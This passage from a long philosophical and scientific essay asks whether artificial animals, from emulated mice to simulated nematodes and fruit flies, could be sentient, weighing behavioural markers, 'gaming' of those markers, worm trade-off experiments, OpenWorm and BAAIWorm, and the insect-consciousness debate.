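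They are also cautious because of the experiments behind the markers. Many of these, including the one with the tone and the puff of air, compare what people do consciously with what they do unconsciously. But everyone who takes part is a conscious being, so the results show only what a human brain can't do without awareness. A machine with no awareness might do the same thing easily by another method. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept this about their own marker, unlimited associative learning. They treat it as a sign of consciousness only in living animals that evolved, and allow that a robot might have it and feel nothing.

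Without shared ancestry or biology, investigators can only compare how a machine works with how an animal works. They could check, for example, whether the machine combines separate streams of information, or whether its later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Browning and Veit consider such comparisons the best stopgap available but doubt that they are reliable. They still recommend precautions, since waiting for certainty could mean harming conscious machines.

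Their pessimism applies better to ordinary machines than to emulations. An emulated mouse has no cells or parents, but its builders copied an organisation that natural selection produced in an animal with both. The emulation therefore preserves much of the mouse apart from its material.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who works on animal and machine minds, is more hopeful about using animal tests on machines in general. He concedes that cheating is easy. A programmer could write a few if-then rules that connect a tone with a later puff of air, and nobody would think the program conscious. Dung therefore proposes counting a test result only if the machine is not *ad hoc*, meaning tailored to that test. He takes the idea from science, where researchers give a theory more credit for predicting a new fact than for being adjusted to fit a known one. It is a good sign if the machine's success surprises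 its designers, or if the machine is older than the test. A machine that nobody would have considered conscious except for its result on one test is probably ad hoc.

Dung recommends demanding tests, including one that other researchers have used on people and rhesus monkeys. A cue flashed on one side of a screen, and a target then always appeared on the other side. When the cue stayed on for 250 milliseconds, both species learned the rule and found the target faster than they did after an uninformative cue. When the cue lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, too short for the people to notice it, both species became slower than normal. Conscious and unconscious perception thus had opposite effects. If a machine that no one had designed or trained for this task showed the same reversal, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Dung would also want the machine's performance to change at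 the same flash length in several unrelated tasks, to rule out the possibility that a stronger signal is simply easier to learn from.

Even then, the test would be about conscious perception, not about whether any of the machine's experiences felt good or bad.

### Why it matters how the builders got the match

Birch describes a robot patient at Imperial College London, intended to teach doctors how hard they can press on someone's body. When a trainee presses, the robot makes a pained expression. The program only registers the pressure and selects the expression, which isn't enough for pain on any credible theory. A visitor who didn't know this might think people were torturing a sentient robot.

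Birch calls this *gaming*. A system games a set of markers when it shows them because people treat them as markers, without having the capacity they normally indicate. Gaming doesn't require an intent to deceive, and the robot's designers had none. He compares it to greenwashing, in which oil companies meet an investment fund's list of environmental criteria and go on selling oil. A marker in an artificial animal is therefore stronger or weaker evidence depending on why it is there, and the reason differs between the three ways of building such an animal.

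In a neuron-by-neuron emulation, behaviour follows from the copied wiring. If an emulated mouse licks its injured paw, it does so because of the same sequence of signals that makes a living mouse lick, not because someone wrote paw-licking into the program. Birch therefore thinks that gaming does not arise for these emulations and that we should take their markers at face value.

That is true of an ideal emulation, but real ones are likely to fall short of the ideal because their builders have to estimate the strengths of the connections. If they adjust these estimates until the virtual mouse moves like mice on film, they have partly trained it to match those films, so its walking would be weaker evidence that they had copied the brain correctly. Any behaviour they did not use for the adjustment would still count in full.

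Birch imagines a population of virtual creatures, about as complex as fruit flies, that evolve in a realistic environment for thousands of generations. Some begin to tend their wounds, avoid places where they were hurt and trade off harm against reward. They have never encountered a real insect, so they can't be mimicking one. Birch would treat them as sentience candidates because the same process, evolution, had led to a similar result.

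The case for sentience in creatures evolved in a simulation is weaker than the case for emulation because only the evolutionary process is the same. Selection favours behaviour that aids survival, and protecting an injured leg may help a creature survive whether or not the leg hurts. If sentience evolved independently several times in animals, that would be some reason to expect it to evolve again in a simulation. Birch thinks it plausible that it arose at least three times, in vertebrates, in arthropods, and in octopuses and their relatives. But Browning and Veit point out that biologists used to think animal eyes evolved separately many times, then found that the same gene, PAX6, underlies them. Sentience may likewise depend on something that all these animals inherited but simulated creatures lack.

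Researchers can also introduce gaming by accident. Awarding points for tending wounds, for example, will produce creatures that tend wounds. The evidence is best when the program rewards only survival and reproduction. This concern is about future simulations, since the ones Birch has seen are crude. In one from 2020, each virtual robot had an artificial network of 410 neurons, more than a worm has, but the network's connections never changed during the robot's lifetime, so it could not learn.

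If a model is trained to imitate recordings that include mice guarding sore paws, a well-trained model will guard its paw because it would score worse if it didn't. The strength of a behaviour as evidence of sentience depends on how much more likely it is in a sentient machine than in one that feels nothing. Guarding is almost certain in both, so it is almost no evidence that the model is sentient.

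Birch thinks gaming is worst in language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about what convinces people that someone has feelings. Recordings of mice contain nothing of that kind, but an artificial mouse trained to imitate real ones can reproduce the markers of sentience just by copying the animal.

The useful evidence would come from behaviour outside the recordings. If engineers trained a model only on healthy mice running and feeding, then damaged its virtual paw, a limp would prove little, since a damaged leg can cause one mechanically. It would be much more surprising if the artificial mouse guarded the paw and gave up food to avoid the place where the damage happened. By Dung's standard this would be a successful prediction, because nobody had fitted the model to that behaviour.

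Imitation still can't be dismissed altogether, because the most efficient way to imitate a brain's output may sometimes be to recreate part of what the brain does. The philosopher David Chalmers has noted, in discussing language models, that no one knows what structures a network may develop to predict its data better. A model trained on enough mouse behaviour might therefore contain something like a mouse's pain system, though we could not tell this from its behaviour alone.

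### Matching the brain as well as the behaviour

Feather and colleagues' NeuroAI Turing Test can be used to look for such a system, because it compares internal activity as well as behaviour. Researchers choose a measure, *M*, of how far apart two sets of recordings from the same situations are. They calculate it for every pair of animals, *M*(*Xᵢ*, *Xⱼ*), and for the model paired with each animal, *M*(*Xₘ*, *Xᵢ*). The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between these two groups of distances, and if the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another.

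For an imitation-trained mouse, comparing the model's internal activity with that of living mice could supply evidence that its behaviour cannot. Researchers could record from the brain regions in which living mice process an injury, then see whether the model's activity changes in a similar way when its own paw is damaged. If they had trained the model only on movement, a close match would be surprising, and would suggest that the network had developed something like the mouse's own way of handling harm, the kind of shared mechanism Shevlin wants to find. An emulation ought to match more easily, and a failure to match would suggest that its builders had made a mistake.

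The significance of passing the test depends on which measure, animals and situations researchers compare, and Feather and colleagues leave those choices to them. On one standard set of recordings from monkeys looking at objects, an image-recognition network already matches a monkey's brain activity about as closely as another monkey's brain does. That network has no body to injure and no desires, so the result has no bearing on whether it feels pain. Sparse data can also make the test too easy, because a comparison based on a few animals may miss a real difference. If engineers start to train models directly on brain recordings, gaming will return at the level of neurons, because the models would match the brain as a result of being trained to do so.

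### Views on which no behaviour would be enough

Some researchers would not attribute feelings to an artificial mouse even if it passed both kinds of test, because of what it is made of or because of limits on what anyone could know about it.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. He doubts that brains run anything like software that could be moved to another machine, because what a neuron does can't be separated from its chemistry or from how it keeps itself alive. He argues that a simulated brain may not be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. He also thinks that experience is rooted in the brain's regulation of the body, and that emotions and moods reflect how well an organism is staying alive. A virtual mouse may have a number that stands for its energy, but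 nothing in it decays when the number reaches zero.

If Seth is right, no digital animal in the series is sentient. But the storm comparison assumes what it is meant to show. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, and the dispute is about whether experience is more like wetness or addition. The link between life and feeling is also hard to test. Every conscious being we know of is alive and belongs to a single family tree, so we can't tell from the evidence whether life is necessary for consciousness or just common to all our examples. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely but doesn't claim to have ruled it out. His view is a good reason to think, as Birch does, that the copy is less likely to be sentient than the animal. But the copy remains a candidate, because Seth's view doesn't make functionalism an unrealistic option.

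The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. It identifies consciousness with the integration of information in a physical system, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when the parts of a system affect one another so much that the whole does something the parts could not do separately. The theory applies to the physical circuitry, which is the same whether a computer is simulating a mouse or running a spreadsheet. Supporters of the theory argue that conventional chips have very low Φ, so even a perfect emulation running on them would experience next to nothing.

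This objection is to a type of hardware, so the same theory could allow an artificial mouse to be conscious if engineers built its brain from physical components that affected one another as neurons do. The theory is also difficult to confirm. Browning and Veit consider Φ one of the more promising measures for machines because it applies to systems made of any material. But they note that nobody knows how much Φ consciousness requires, and that we would already have to know which systems are conscious to find out. The theory can therefore lower our confidence that a digital mouse is sentient, but it can't justify treating the mouse as a mere object.

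Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks we should be agnostic about artificial consciousness because the evidence supports neither the functionalists who expect it nor the biological naturalists who reject it. What scientists have learned about consciousness comes from studying living organisms, in which the computations and the biology always occur together, so the findings don't show which of them matters. Better artificial animals would not settle the question, because however well they behaved, we still could not tell whether the missing biology was essential.

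Agnosticism does not by itself defeat Birch's argument. He asks only for a realistic possibility of sentience, and someone who cannot tell whether an emulated mouse is sentient has not shown that its sentience is unrealistic. But he does require some positive evidence. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines a person who insists that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but is fine on Wednesdays. No one can prove this false, but the person gives us no reason to act on it. An agnostic could argue that we also have no reason to act on the possibility that the artificial mouse is sentient, because markers stop being evidence in non-biological systems.

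Agnosticism about sentience is hard to accept for an exact emulation. Its builders have copied the organisation that produces the behaviour in an animal that almost everyone believes can suffer, and a credible theory implies that this organisation is what matters for sentience. Agnosticism is much easier to defend for an artificial mouse trained by imitation, which guards its paw because the mice in its training data did.

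## The artificial worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. It lives in rotting vegetation, eats bacteria and survives for two or three weeks. Most are hermaphrodites with 302 neurons, and the rest are males with 385. In 1986 Sydney Brenner's team in Cambridge published a wiring diagram of the hermaphrodite's nervous system. The team cut a worm into several thousand ultrathin slices, scanned them with an electron microscope and traced the neurons from image to image by hand (Weir, *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, 2026).

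The worm is one of the easiest animals to copy neuron by neuron, yet after many years of work, the copies still do much less than the living worm. The living worm does enough that people argue about whether it can suffer.

### What the living worm can do

Worms learn by association. *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (Irvine, 2020) describes an experiment in which worms were exposed to an odour in harmfully acidic surroundings and then avoided it for up to 24 hours, a long time for an animal that lives a few weeks. Worms can also reverse a preference. They normally crawl towards salt, but after 15 minutes or more with salt and no food they crawl away from it. The aversion wears off within another five minutes.

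Worms given the painkiller morphine do less to avoid dangerously hot areas. Worms also produce opioid-like substances, which dampen their reactions to harm when food is present.

Worms also sleep. Becerra, Calixto and Orio report in *The Conscious Nematode* (2023) that young worms sleep for about two hours at the end of each larval stage and catch up if they miss some. During sleep, about three-quarters of the neurons that are active in a waking worm become inactive. The anaesthetic isoflurane affects worms much as it affects vertebrates, but propofol, which reliably makes people unconscious, does not.

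Becerra and colleagues looked for signs of minimal consciousness, meaning any experience, whether or not it feels good or bad. Their list of six features draws heavily on the theory of unlimited associative learning. They judged that worms clearly have two of them: distinct global states, such as sleep and waking, and the ability to combine information from several senses. They answered "perhaps" for flexible judgements of good and bad and for a sense of the worm's own body, and "not known" for selective attention and for mental states that are about something in the world. Worms have failed tests that required them to connect two events separated by a gap in time, and nobody has shown that they can learn a combination of features as distinct from its parts.

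Part of the case for integration is a calculation of Φ, the quantity that integrated information theory identifies with consciousness. Other researchers had reduced 277 of the worm's neurons to a network of six nodes, simulated the network and obtained a positive value for a stand-in for Φ. This is weak evidence because, according to the theory, even a very simple system has some Φ if its parts feed signals back to one another, and because six simulated nodes are a poor substitute for 277 real neurons.

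### A hungry worm at a dangerous barrier

The most debated behaviour is a trade-off between food and danger. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues studied it in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans* (2016), using concentrated fructose, which can dry a worm out and kill it. On a plate of agar jelly, they made a fructose ring one centimetre across and put two tiny drops of diacetyl, which smells of food to a worm, outside it. They then placed ten worms in the middle of the ring and counted how many had left after 15 minutes.

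With a 2-molar ring and no smell of food, about 30% of the worms left. Adding a food smell, diacetyl, raised this to 80%, except in mutants that could not detect it. When the researchers strengthened the ring to 3 molar, almost no well-fed worms left, even with the smell. But after an hour without food about half left, and after five hours more did. The worms were therefore responding to the strength of the barrier, the smell of food and their own hunger.

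The team also worked out much of the circuit. A pair of neurons called AWA detects diacetyl, and a pair called ASH detects the fructose and several other kinds of harm. Both pairs influence a third pair, called RIM, through intermediate neurons. The smell of food makes RIM less active, and danger makes it more active. When RIM is active, the worm is more likely to back up and turn.

Surprisingly, RIM affected how much danger a worm would tolerate through a chemical called tyramine, not through its direct connections to the neurons that control movement. When RIM is active enough, it releases tyramine, which spreads to ASH and makes it more sensitive to the fructose. ASH then excites RIM further, so the response to danger builds over several minutes. An hour of hunger inhibits RIM, which weakens this loop, and more worms cross. Supporting this explanation, adding tyramine to the plate made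 hungry worms as cautious as fed ones, and silencing RIM in fed worms made about half of them cross. Longer hunger also works through other routes, which the team did not identify.

A hungry worm may therefore never compare food with danger, and hunger may just turn down its danger detector. This would not show that the worm feels nothing. As Irvine points out, animals with harm receptors generally seem to have some way of damping the signals from them, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that mammals feel pain.

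Researchers have since found similar behaviour with other threats and internal states. Hungry worms usually avoid a pheromone that makes worms disperse, but *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* reports that they stop avoiding it when it is mixed with enough food extract. According to *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, a gut infection can override the effect of hunger on such decisions.

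### How many of the eight criteria worms meet

Trade-offs are one of the eight criteria that Birch and colleagues used for octopuses and crabs. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that anyone who applied the criteria evenly would have to find "substantial evidence" of sentience in nematodes. She thinks science already gives us ample confidence that they meet four criteria besides trade-offs: harm receptors, brain regions that integrate information, responses to painkillers and sophisticated associative learning. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, include trade-offs and count five, enough for Birch's team to call the evidence strong. Birch himself is confident only that nematodes have harm receptors.

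| Criterion | Evidence in worms | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm receptors | ASH and other neurons respond to harmful chemicals, heat or touch | Birch, Andrews, Zalucki and colleagues |
| Brain regions that combine senses | A ring of neurons in the head does this | Andrews, Zalucki and colleagues |
| Pathways from the receptors to those regions | ASH connects to neurons in the ring | Nobody |
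| Painkillers change the response to harm | Morphine weakens avoidance of heat | Andrews, Zalucki and colleagues |
| Motivational trade-offs | Hungry worms cross a stronger barrier | Zalucki and colleagues |
| Flexible protection of injuries | None cited | Nobody |
| Learning about harm | Worms avoid an odour for up to 24 hours | Andrews, Zalucki and colleagues |
| Valuing painkillers | Irvine knew of no comparable test | Nobody |

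Nobody counts the pathways, which is odd because the circuit that Zalucki and colleagues describe runs from a harm receptor to a neuron that combines the receptor's signals with others. If the ring in the worm's head counts as an integrating region, the connections into it should probably count too. The worm would then meet six criteria, as many as an adult fly.

A strict reader could reject most of these. Since 2022 the learning criterion has required more than simple association, and most of the learning shown in worms is simple. Hunger makes the worm's danger detector less sensitive, but this may not be flexible enough to meet the trade-off criterion. The worm can therefore score anywhere from one to six, depending on how demanding the criteria are meant to be.

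Andrews draws a much broader conclusion. She thinks researchers should stop asking which animals are conscious, assume that all of them are, and investigate what their experiences are like and what produces them. This might well help research, because a worm's 302 neurons are easier to study than the billions in a monkey's brain. But a working assumption isn't evidence that worms feel anything, let alone pain. It also leaves open whether a simulated worm shares whatever makes a living one conscious.

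### Do worms discredit the markers?

Irvine reasons in the opposite direction. She assumes that worms feel no pain and infers that any supposed sign of pain they show must be a poor one. She applied this test to 14 signs proposed by the biologist Lynne Sneddon and colleagues, whose list overlaps with Birch's. Harm receptors, stress reactions and the body's own painkillers all fail the test. She accepts long-term avoidance and trade-offs only in more demanding forms. Learning to avoid a particular place is the only sign she accepts without such conditions.

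She also explains how weak signs of pain came to look strong. Researchers can judge how much pain a rat is in from the shape of its eyes, cheeks and whiskers, which works because they already accept that rats feel pain. The grimace is more or less a reflex, so it would not persuade anyone who doubted that rats feel pain. Many of the signs researchers look for in fish and crabs come from studies of this kind.

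Irvine admits that her starting assumption may beg the question, but she defends it on the grounds that worms have very few neurons and arguably little centralised processing. Someone who started by assuming that worms are probably sentient could instead keep all the markers. Irvine doesn't conclude that simple animals in general feel nothing. She is impressed by hermit crabs, whose behaviour is more elaborate than a worm's. They inspect a new shell by sight and touch, assess its size, shape, strength and weight, and remember what they find for up to 40 minutes.

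Zalucki and colleagues begin by supposing that worms are sentient, and ask which neurons would have to produce their feelings. They chose a trade-off between food and octanol, which has a smell that worms dislike. When worms are feeding, they back away from octanol quickly but briefly, then carry on. Hungry worms take longer to react, then turn and leave for good. The team identified five types of neuron that are enough to produce this trade-off, using experiments in which other researchers had destroyed, silenced or switched on particular neurons. Two types of sensory neuron, ASH and AWC, send signals to a third type, AIB, which combines them. RIM adjusts the response, and AVA triggers the reversal.

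If a trade-off required feeling, the feeling would have to arise in this small circuit. But the team found much the same layered arrangement in the circuit for a mammal's stretch reflex, in the retina and in the first visual area of the cortex, and they argue that none of these produces experience. The retina, for example, can't be where seeing happens, because people see flashes when surgeons stimulate the optic nerve directly. The team concludes that trade-offs are not good evidence of experience in worms.

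This is a strong argument against the idea that every trade-off involves feeling, but a weaker one against sentience in worms, since a worm's feelings, if it has any, might depend on the rest of its nervous system. The circuits also differ in ways that could matter. For instance, the worm's circuit has more feedback than the retina and less than the visual cortex. The team also asks what is left for feelings to explain once we know the circuit behind a behaviour. If that is a reason to doubt that worms have feelings, it is also a reason to doubt that mice do. As Zalucki and colleagues note, researchers have already found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that drive a hungry mouse to look for food, and few people would infer that mice don't feel hungry.

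In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) agree that a simple trade-off proves little, but they would refine the marker instead of dropping it. They describe seven ways an animal might make a trade-off, four of which involve feelings. For example, an animal might feel hunger and pain together and act on whichever is stronger. They place the hungry worm under one of the three that don't involve feelings, in which unconscious drives suppress one another.

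Their reason is that the mechanism is simple. Whether a worm moves forward or backs up depends on a weighted sum of attractive and repellent signals, which sometimes converge on a single neuron. Diacetyl is a sign of food rather than food itself, but nothing suggests that worms register the difference. Bumblebees, by contrast, decide before landing when they choose between a hot feeder with rich sugar and a cool one with less, so they must be using what they remember about each feeder.

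Brown and Birch go further and say that the worm's trade-offs have none of the features that would make them good evidence of sentience, such as combining several senses, combining information over time, using memory and attention, and representing things in the surrounding world. This may be a little too strong. The fructose experiment tested two senses at once. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the slow build-up of tyramine works as a form of memory, and they compare RIM's influence on ASH to the way higher regions of a mammal's brain direct attention. But these are rudimentary versions of those features at best, and a lingering chemical is very different from remembering where a hot feeder was.

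The more important question is whether worms represent space. Irvine gives this a lot of weight, as do Brown and Birch, and it is the main reason Andrew Barron and Colin Klein treat insects, but not nematodes, as conscious. The evidence is less one-sided than it used to be. In 2021 researchers trained worms to find food in a T-shaped maze using touch and their sense of body position. The worms still made the correct turn after the researchers removed the food cues. Zalucki and colleagues take this to mean that worms use a map of their surroundings. The worms may instead have learned a simpler habit of turning one way when the floor or walls feel a certain way. Further experiments could distinguish the two explanations. Brown and Birch accept that worms may yet turn out to be sentient.

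### Attempts to build an artificial worm

Zador and colleagues list weighing rewards against threats, a common marker of sentience, among the abilities that even worms have. To pass a full embodied Turing test at this first stage, an artificial worm would therefore have to stay inside the strong fructose ring when fed and often cross it when hungry.

Ghosh and colleagues reproduced this one behaviour with a program that had only five model neurons (AWA, ASH, RIM and two that bend the body) plus the tyramine loop. The program steered a virtual worm around a virtual ring. They adjusted it by hand until it matched how often well-fed worms left the ring, with and without the smell of food, for both ordinary worms and mutants without the tyramine receptor. To imitate hunger, they then inhibited RIM and changed nothing else, choosing the amount of inhibition to match the share of hungry ordinary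 worms that left the ring when they could smell food. The program also reproduced the general pattern of hunger's effects on the mutants, and on both kinds of worm when there was no food to smell, although they had not fitted it to those results.

By Leonard Dung's standard this was a modest success, because the program did something nobody had tuned it to do. This is good evidence that the team had understood how worms make this decision, but it is hardly evidence that the program felt hungry, since it had only five model neurons. If so simple a program can make the trade-off, seeing the same trade-off in a far more detailed artificial worm should do little to convince us that the worm is sentient.

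Copying the whole animal is much harder. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, aims to simulate the worm's entire nervous system and body. In 2014 a developer connected with the project used a simplified version of the nervous system to control the Lego robot that set Birch thinking about emulations. Each simulated neuron added up the signals from its neighbours, weighted by the number of connections between them, and fired when the total passed a threshold. A sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose, and the signals that would have gone to its muscles drove the wheels. The robot moved forward, then stopped and backed up when it came close to a wall, though nobody had written a rule telling it to. But the resemblance to a worm was loose, and a robot that can only go forward, reverse or turn will do something wormlike fairly often.

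Weir notes that OpenWorm is still unfinished after 15 years. The connectome alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects the next, or reliably show whether that effect is excitatory or inhibitory. The connectome also differs between worms. According to Zalucki and colleagues, about 800 connections are present in every adult worm, and about as many others vary.

Some signals also bypass the wiring. RIM has no synapse onto ASH, so the wiring diagram doesn't show the tyramine loop that helps determine whether a hungry worm crosses the ring. A mutant without the tyramine receptor could have exactly the same connections as an ordinary worm and still cross a barrier that the ordinary worm would not. Weir adds that 302 neurons make a simple system only if complicated processes inside each neuron have little effect on what it does.

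BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most detailed recent simulations of the worm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes how it works. The simulation models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical signals. These neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft virtual body, and what happens to the body in its simulated surroundings affects the neurons. Its builders combined the connectome with recordings from single neurons and from the whole brain.

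The virtual body moves realistically. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, reports that a simulation of the worm's brain and body can use feedback from its senses to move towards attractive substances, much as living worms do. But BAAIWorm's builders used recorded brain activity to make the network's activity realistic, so a match with similar recordings would be weak evidence that the model is a faithful copy.

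Other projects are narrower. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines the connectome with models of neural activity and the body to identify which pathways from sensing to movement produce particular behaviours. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes running worm networks on Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed to imitate how neurons signal in brief spikes. The paper builds on the format that OpenWorm uses to describe neurons, and it lists incomplete biological data among the main obstacles to simulating nervous systems.

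None of these is an emulation in Birch's sense. BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and crawling towards a pleasant smell isn't one of the eight criteria. A virtual worm would be a much better match if it learned to avoid an odour, caught up on lost sleep and took more risks when hungry, and if it did these things because of the wiring and chemistry its builders had copied.

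### How a perfect copy would be classified

Even if somebody built a complete emulation that did everything a living worm does, Birch would not treat it as a sentience candidate on current evidence. It could be an investigation priority at best, like the living worm, whose behaviour seems to depend on the stimuli present at the time. If new research made the living worm a candidate, his argument for emulations would apply to the emulation too.

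The eight criteria are the rule most likely to give a different answer. By Birch's count, the worm meets one of them, and its copy has no claim to sentience. If the worm meets five, as Zalucki and colleagues calculate, it passes the usual threshold, and anyone who accepts Birch's argument about emulations should take a complete copy seriously as a candidate for sentience. But Zalucki and colleagues don't believe that worms are sentient, and they see the worm's high score as a problem for the criteria. Even if the real worm meets five, an imitation-trained worm would have a much weaker claim.

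The other rules give the artificial worm no better claim. Living worms have not shown unlimited associative learning, and none of the five positions on the brain clearly includes them. The New York Declaration doesn't mention them, and British, European and American animal welfare laws don't cover them.

The worm is therefore the threshold for artificial animals only under a loose rule, such as one that includes investigation priorities or counts the eight criteria generously. Birch recommends research before precautions for investigation priorities. The most useful research would be on living worms, particularly on whether they can remember where things are and learn to connect events separated by a gap in time.

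## The artificial fly

Birch counts the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, but not the worm, as a sentience candidate, so a complete copy of a fly would be the first in the series with a serious claim to be treated as possibly sentient. In March 2026 a start-up showed a virtual fly that walked to its food partly under the control of a simulated brain. In September hobbyists connected a map of another fly's nervous system to video games, and a few onlookers worried that somebody was torturing the virtual flies.

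That worry is reasonable only if living flies can suffer and the copies share whatever gives flies that ability. The evidence about living flies is easy to overstate because many of the most striking insect experiments used bees.

### Why a fly's brain might be enough

In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016), the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron argue that insects have experiences, meaning awareness of the world without any reflection on it. Their argument starts from brain injuries in people. Damage to the cortex can take away whole kinds of experience, but no part of the cortex seems necessary for having any experience at all, whereas damage to the midbrain threatens all experience. Many general anaesthetics also act mainly beneath the cortex, and renewed activity there predicts recovery from anaesthesia, coma and the vegetative state.

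They turn to Bjorn Merker's theory for an explanation. When the image on an animal's eyes shifts, the animal has to work out whether it moved or the world did. Doing this once, using a single model of the body in its surroundings, is more efficient than doing it separately for each sense. The vertebrate midbrain builds such a model from sight, hearing, touch and balance. Neighbouring structures add information about hunger and other needs, and the combination determines what the animal does next. Merker thinks that this gives the animal a point of view, and that having a point of view makes experience possible.

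An insect's brain looks nothing like a midbrain but seems to do much the same work. In flies, the central complex combines sight with the sense of the body's movements and corrects for the fly's own turning. Structures called mushroom bodies store what an insect has learned. Small clusters of neurons signal hunger, sleepiness and reward, and in a region connected to all of these, possible actions compete until one is selected. Klein and Barron conclude that if this kind of processing gives vertebrates the capacity for experience, it does the same for insects. They don't see the insect brain's small size as an obstacle, because a few neurons in a honeybee do a similar job to the human nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system that is bigger than the bee's entire brain.

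Their standard excludes many animals. Box jellyfish hunt with well-developed eyes, but each sense organ steers its own part of the body, with no central control. Nematodes come closer to meeting the standard, since they can learn and have a centralised nervous system that combines several senses. But Klein and Barron argue that worms have no spatial senses and so cannot represent where they or other things are. Hungry worms move faster and scatter at random, while hungry ants and bees travel back to places where they once found food. The 2021 maze experiment on worms weakens this contrast slightly, though turning the right way in a small maze is a much simpler task than returning to a distant flower.

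*The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes Klein and Barron's reasoning as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory. Critics can therefore dispute either the resemblance between insect and vertebrate brains or the theory used to infer consciousness from it.

Merker had denied the resemblance, relying on an older account of the insect nervous system in which the brain gathers sensations and the nerve clusters that serve the legs choose the actions. That account drew partly on Rodney Brooks's design for a walking robot. Klein and Barron reply that it is out of date. Small injuries close to the central complex can leave an insect unable to act of its own accord, which would be surprising if the nerve clusters serving its legs chose its actions.

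The theory is more vulnerable. According to *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), the consensus in neuroscience is that people need a cortex to feel anything. The paper objects that Merker defended his theory with the movements of rats that had lost their cortex and the behaviour of children born without most of theirs. It argues that a brain feels something only if it contains networks that predict and monitor its own processing, and that the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections to do this for harmful stimuli.

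Klein and Barron had answered an earlier version of this objection in *Insect consciousness* (2016). They say that if monitoring just means summarising signals or feeding them back to earlier stages, insects do it, and if it means an inner observer watching the signals, we would still have to explain how the observer has experiences. They also suggest that the human cortex may have taken over work the midbrain used to do, so an animal that has lost its cortex isn't comparable to one that never had one. This is plausible, but it weakens their argument. If the human midbrain now depends on a cortex to produce experience, brain injuries in people can't show that a midbrain alone would be enough, and a fly brain's likeness to a midbrain is weaker evidence that flies are sentient. Klein and Barron accept that current evidence will not settle the matter.

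Other critics ask why a bee or a fly couldn't do all this without feeling anything, as a "natural zombie". The biologist Shelley Adamo asked what a robot would gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron answer that pain lets an animal weigh an injury against its other needs, whereas a reflex would only pull the leg away. That explains why pain might be useful, but it doesn't show that weighing requires pain. The five-neuron program that imitated a hungry worm suggests that simple weighing doesn't.

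Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, answer the same objection differently. They doubt that evolution would be wasteful enough to produce animals that merely pretend to pass tests of consciousness. A robot that passes them shows little about insects, because engineers know in advance what behaviour they want and can produce it in an entirely different way. This is a reasonable defence of the living fly, but it doesn't support an artificial one, whose builders also know what behaviour they want.

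### What bees do

The clearest example of an insect trade-off comes from bumblebees. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues let bees into an arena one at a time to drink from four feeders. Two held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, marked with a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. After a round with every feeder at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

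When all four feeders were equally sweet, the hot pair's share of feeding visits fell from 50% to 30%. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees kept drinking from the hot ones. Bees can't tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it, yet their landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last. They had learned to choose by colour or position rather than only reacting to what they touched, so the trade-off took place in the brain and used memory.

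Bees have also passed a test that welfare scientists designed for rats. Chittka and colleagues describe bumblebees that learned to expect sugar at a blue target and none at a green one, and then saw a turquoise one. Bees that had just received a surprise droplet of sugar flew to the turquoise target faster, as if they were more optimistic, and the effect depended on the brain chemical dopamine. In another experiment, bees repeatedly returned to roll small balls around without any reward.

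Other results are less encouraging. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has reviewed the evidence on invertebrates, injured honeybees ate more than uninjured ones but showed no greater preference for food containing morphine. One such study, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, recommends testing trade-offs as another way to look for pain. Barron and a colleague also found that honeybees left a visual task more often when it was difficult, as if they knew they were unsure. Klein and Barron admit that a bee may just leave when it can't tell the two options apart and finds them equally attractive.

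None of this automatically applies to flies. Bees and fruit flies both have a central complex and mushroom bodies, which is some reason to expect similar abilities, but an engineer who wants to match a fruit fly has to reproduce the abilities of fruit flies rather than those of bees.

### What fruit flies do

*Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies learn to avoid an odour associated with electric shocks after a single trial, and still avoid it 24 hours later. If the odour comes just after the shock, they learn to approach it instead, as though it meant relief. Rethink Priorities reports that flies can also learn that a colour signals punishment in one setting and reward in another.

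The evidence that fruit flies make trade-offs is less detailed than the evidence for bumblebees. In one experiment that Rethink Priorities cites, flies put up with electric shocks to reach a cue they had learned to associate with alcohol. In another, a passing shadow made well-fed flies scatter, but starving flies went on eating. Hunger may simply have made the starving flies respond less to threats, as it seems to do in worms. The shock experiment is better evidence because the flies were pursuing something whose value they had learned.

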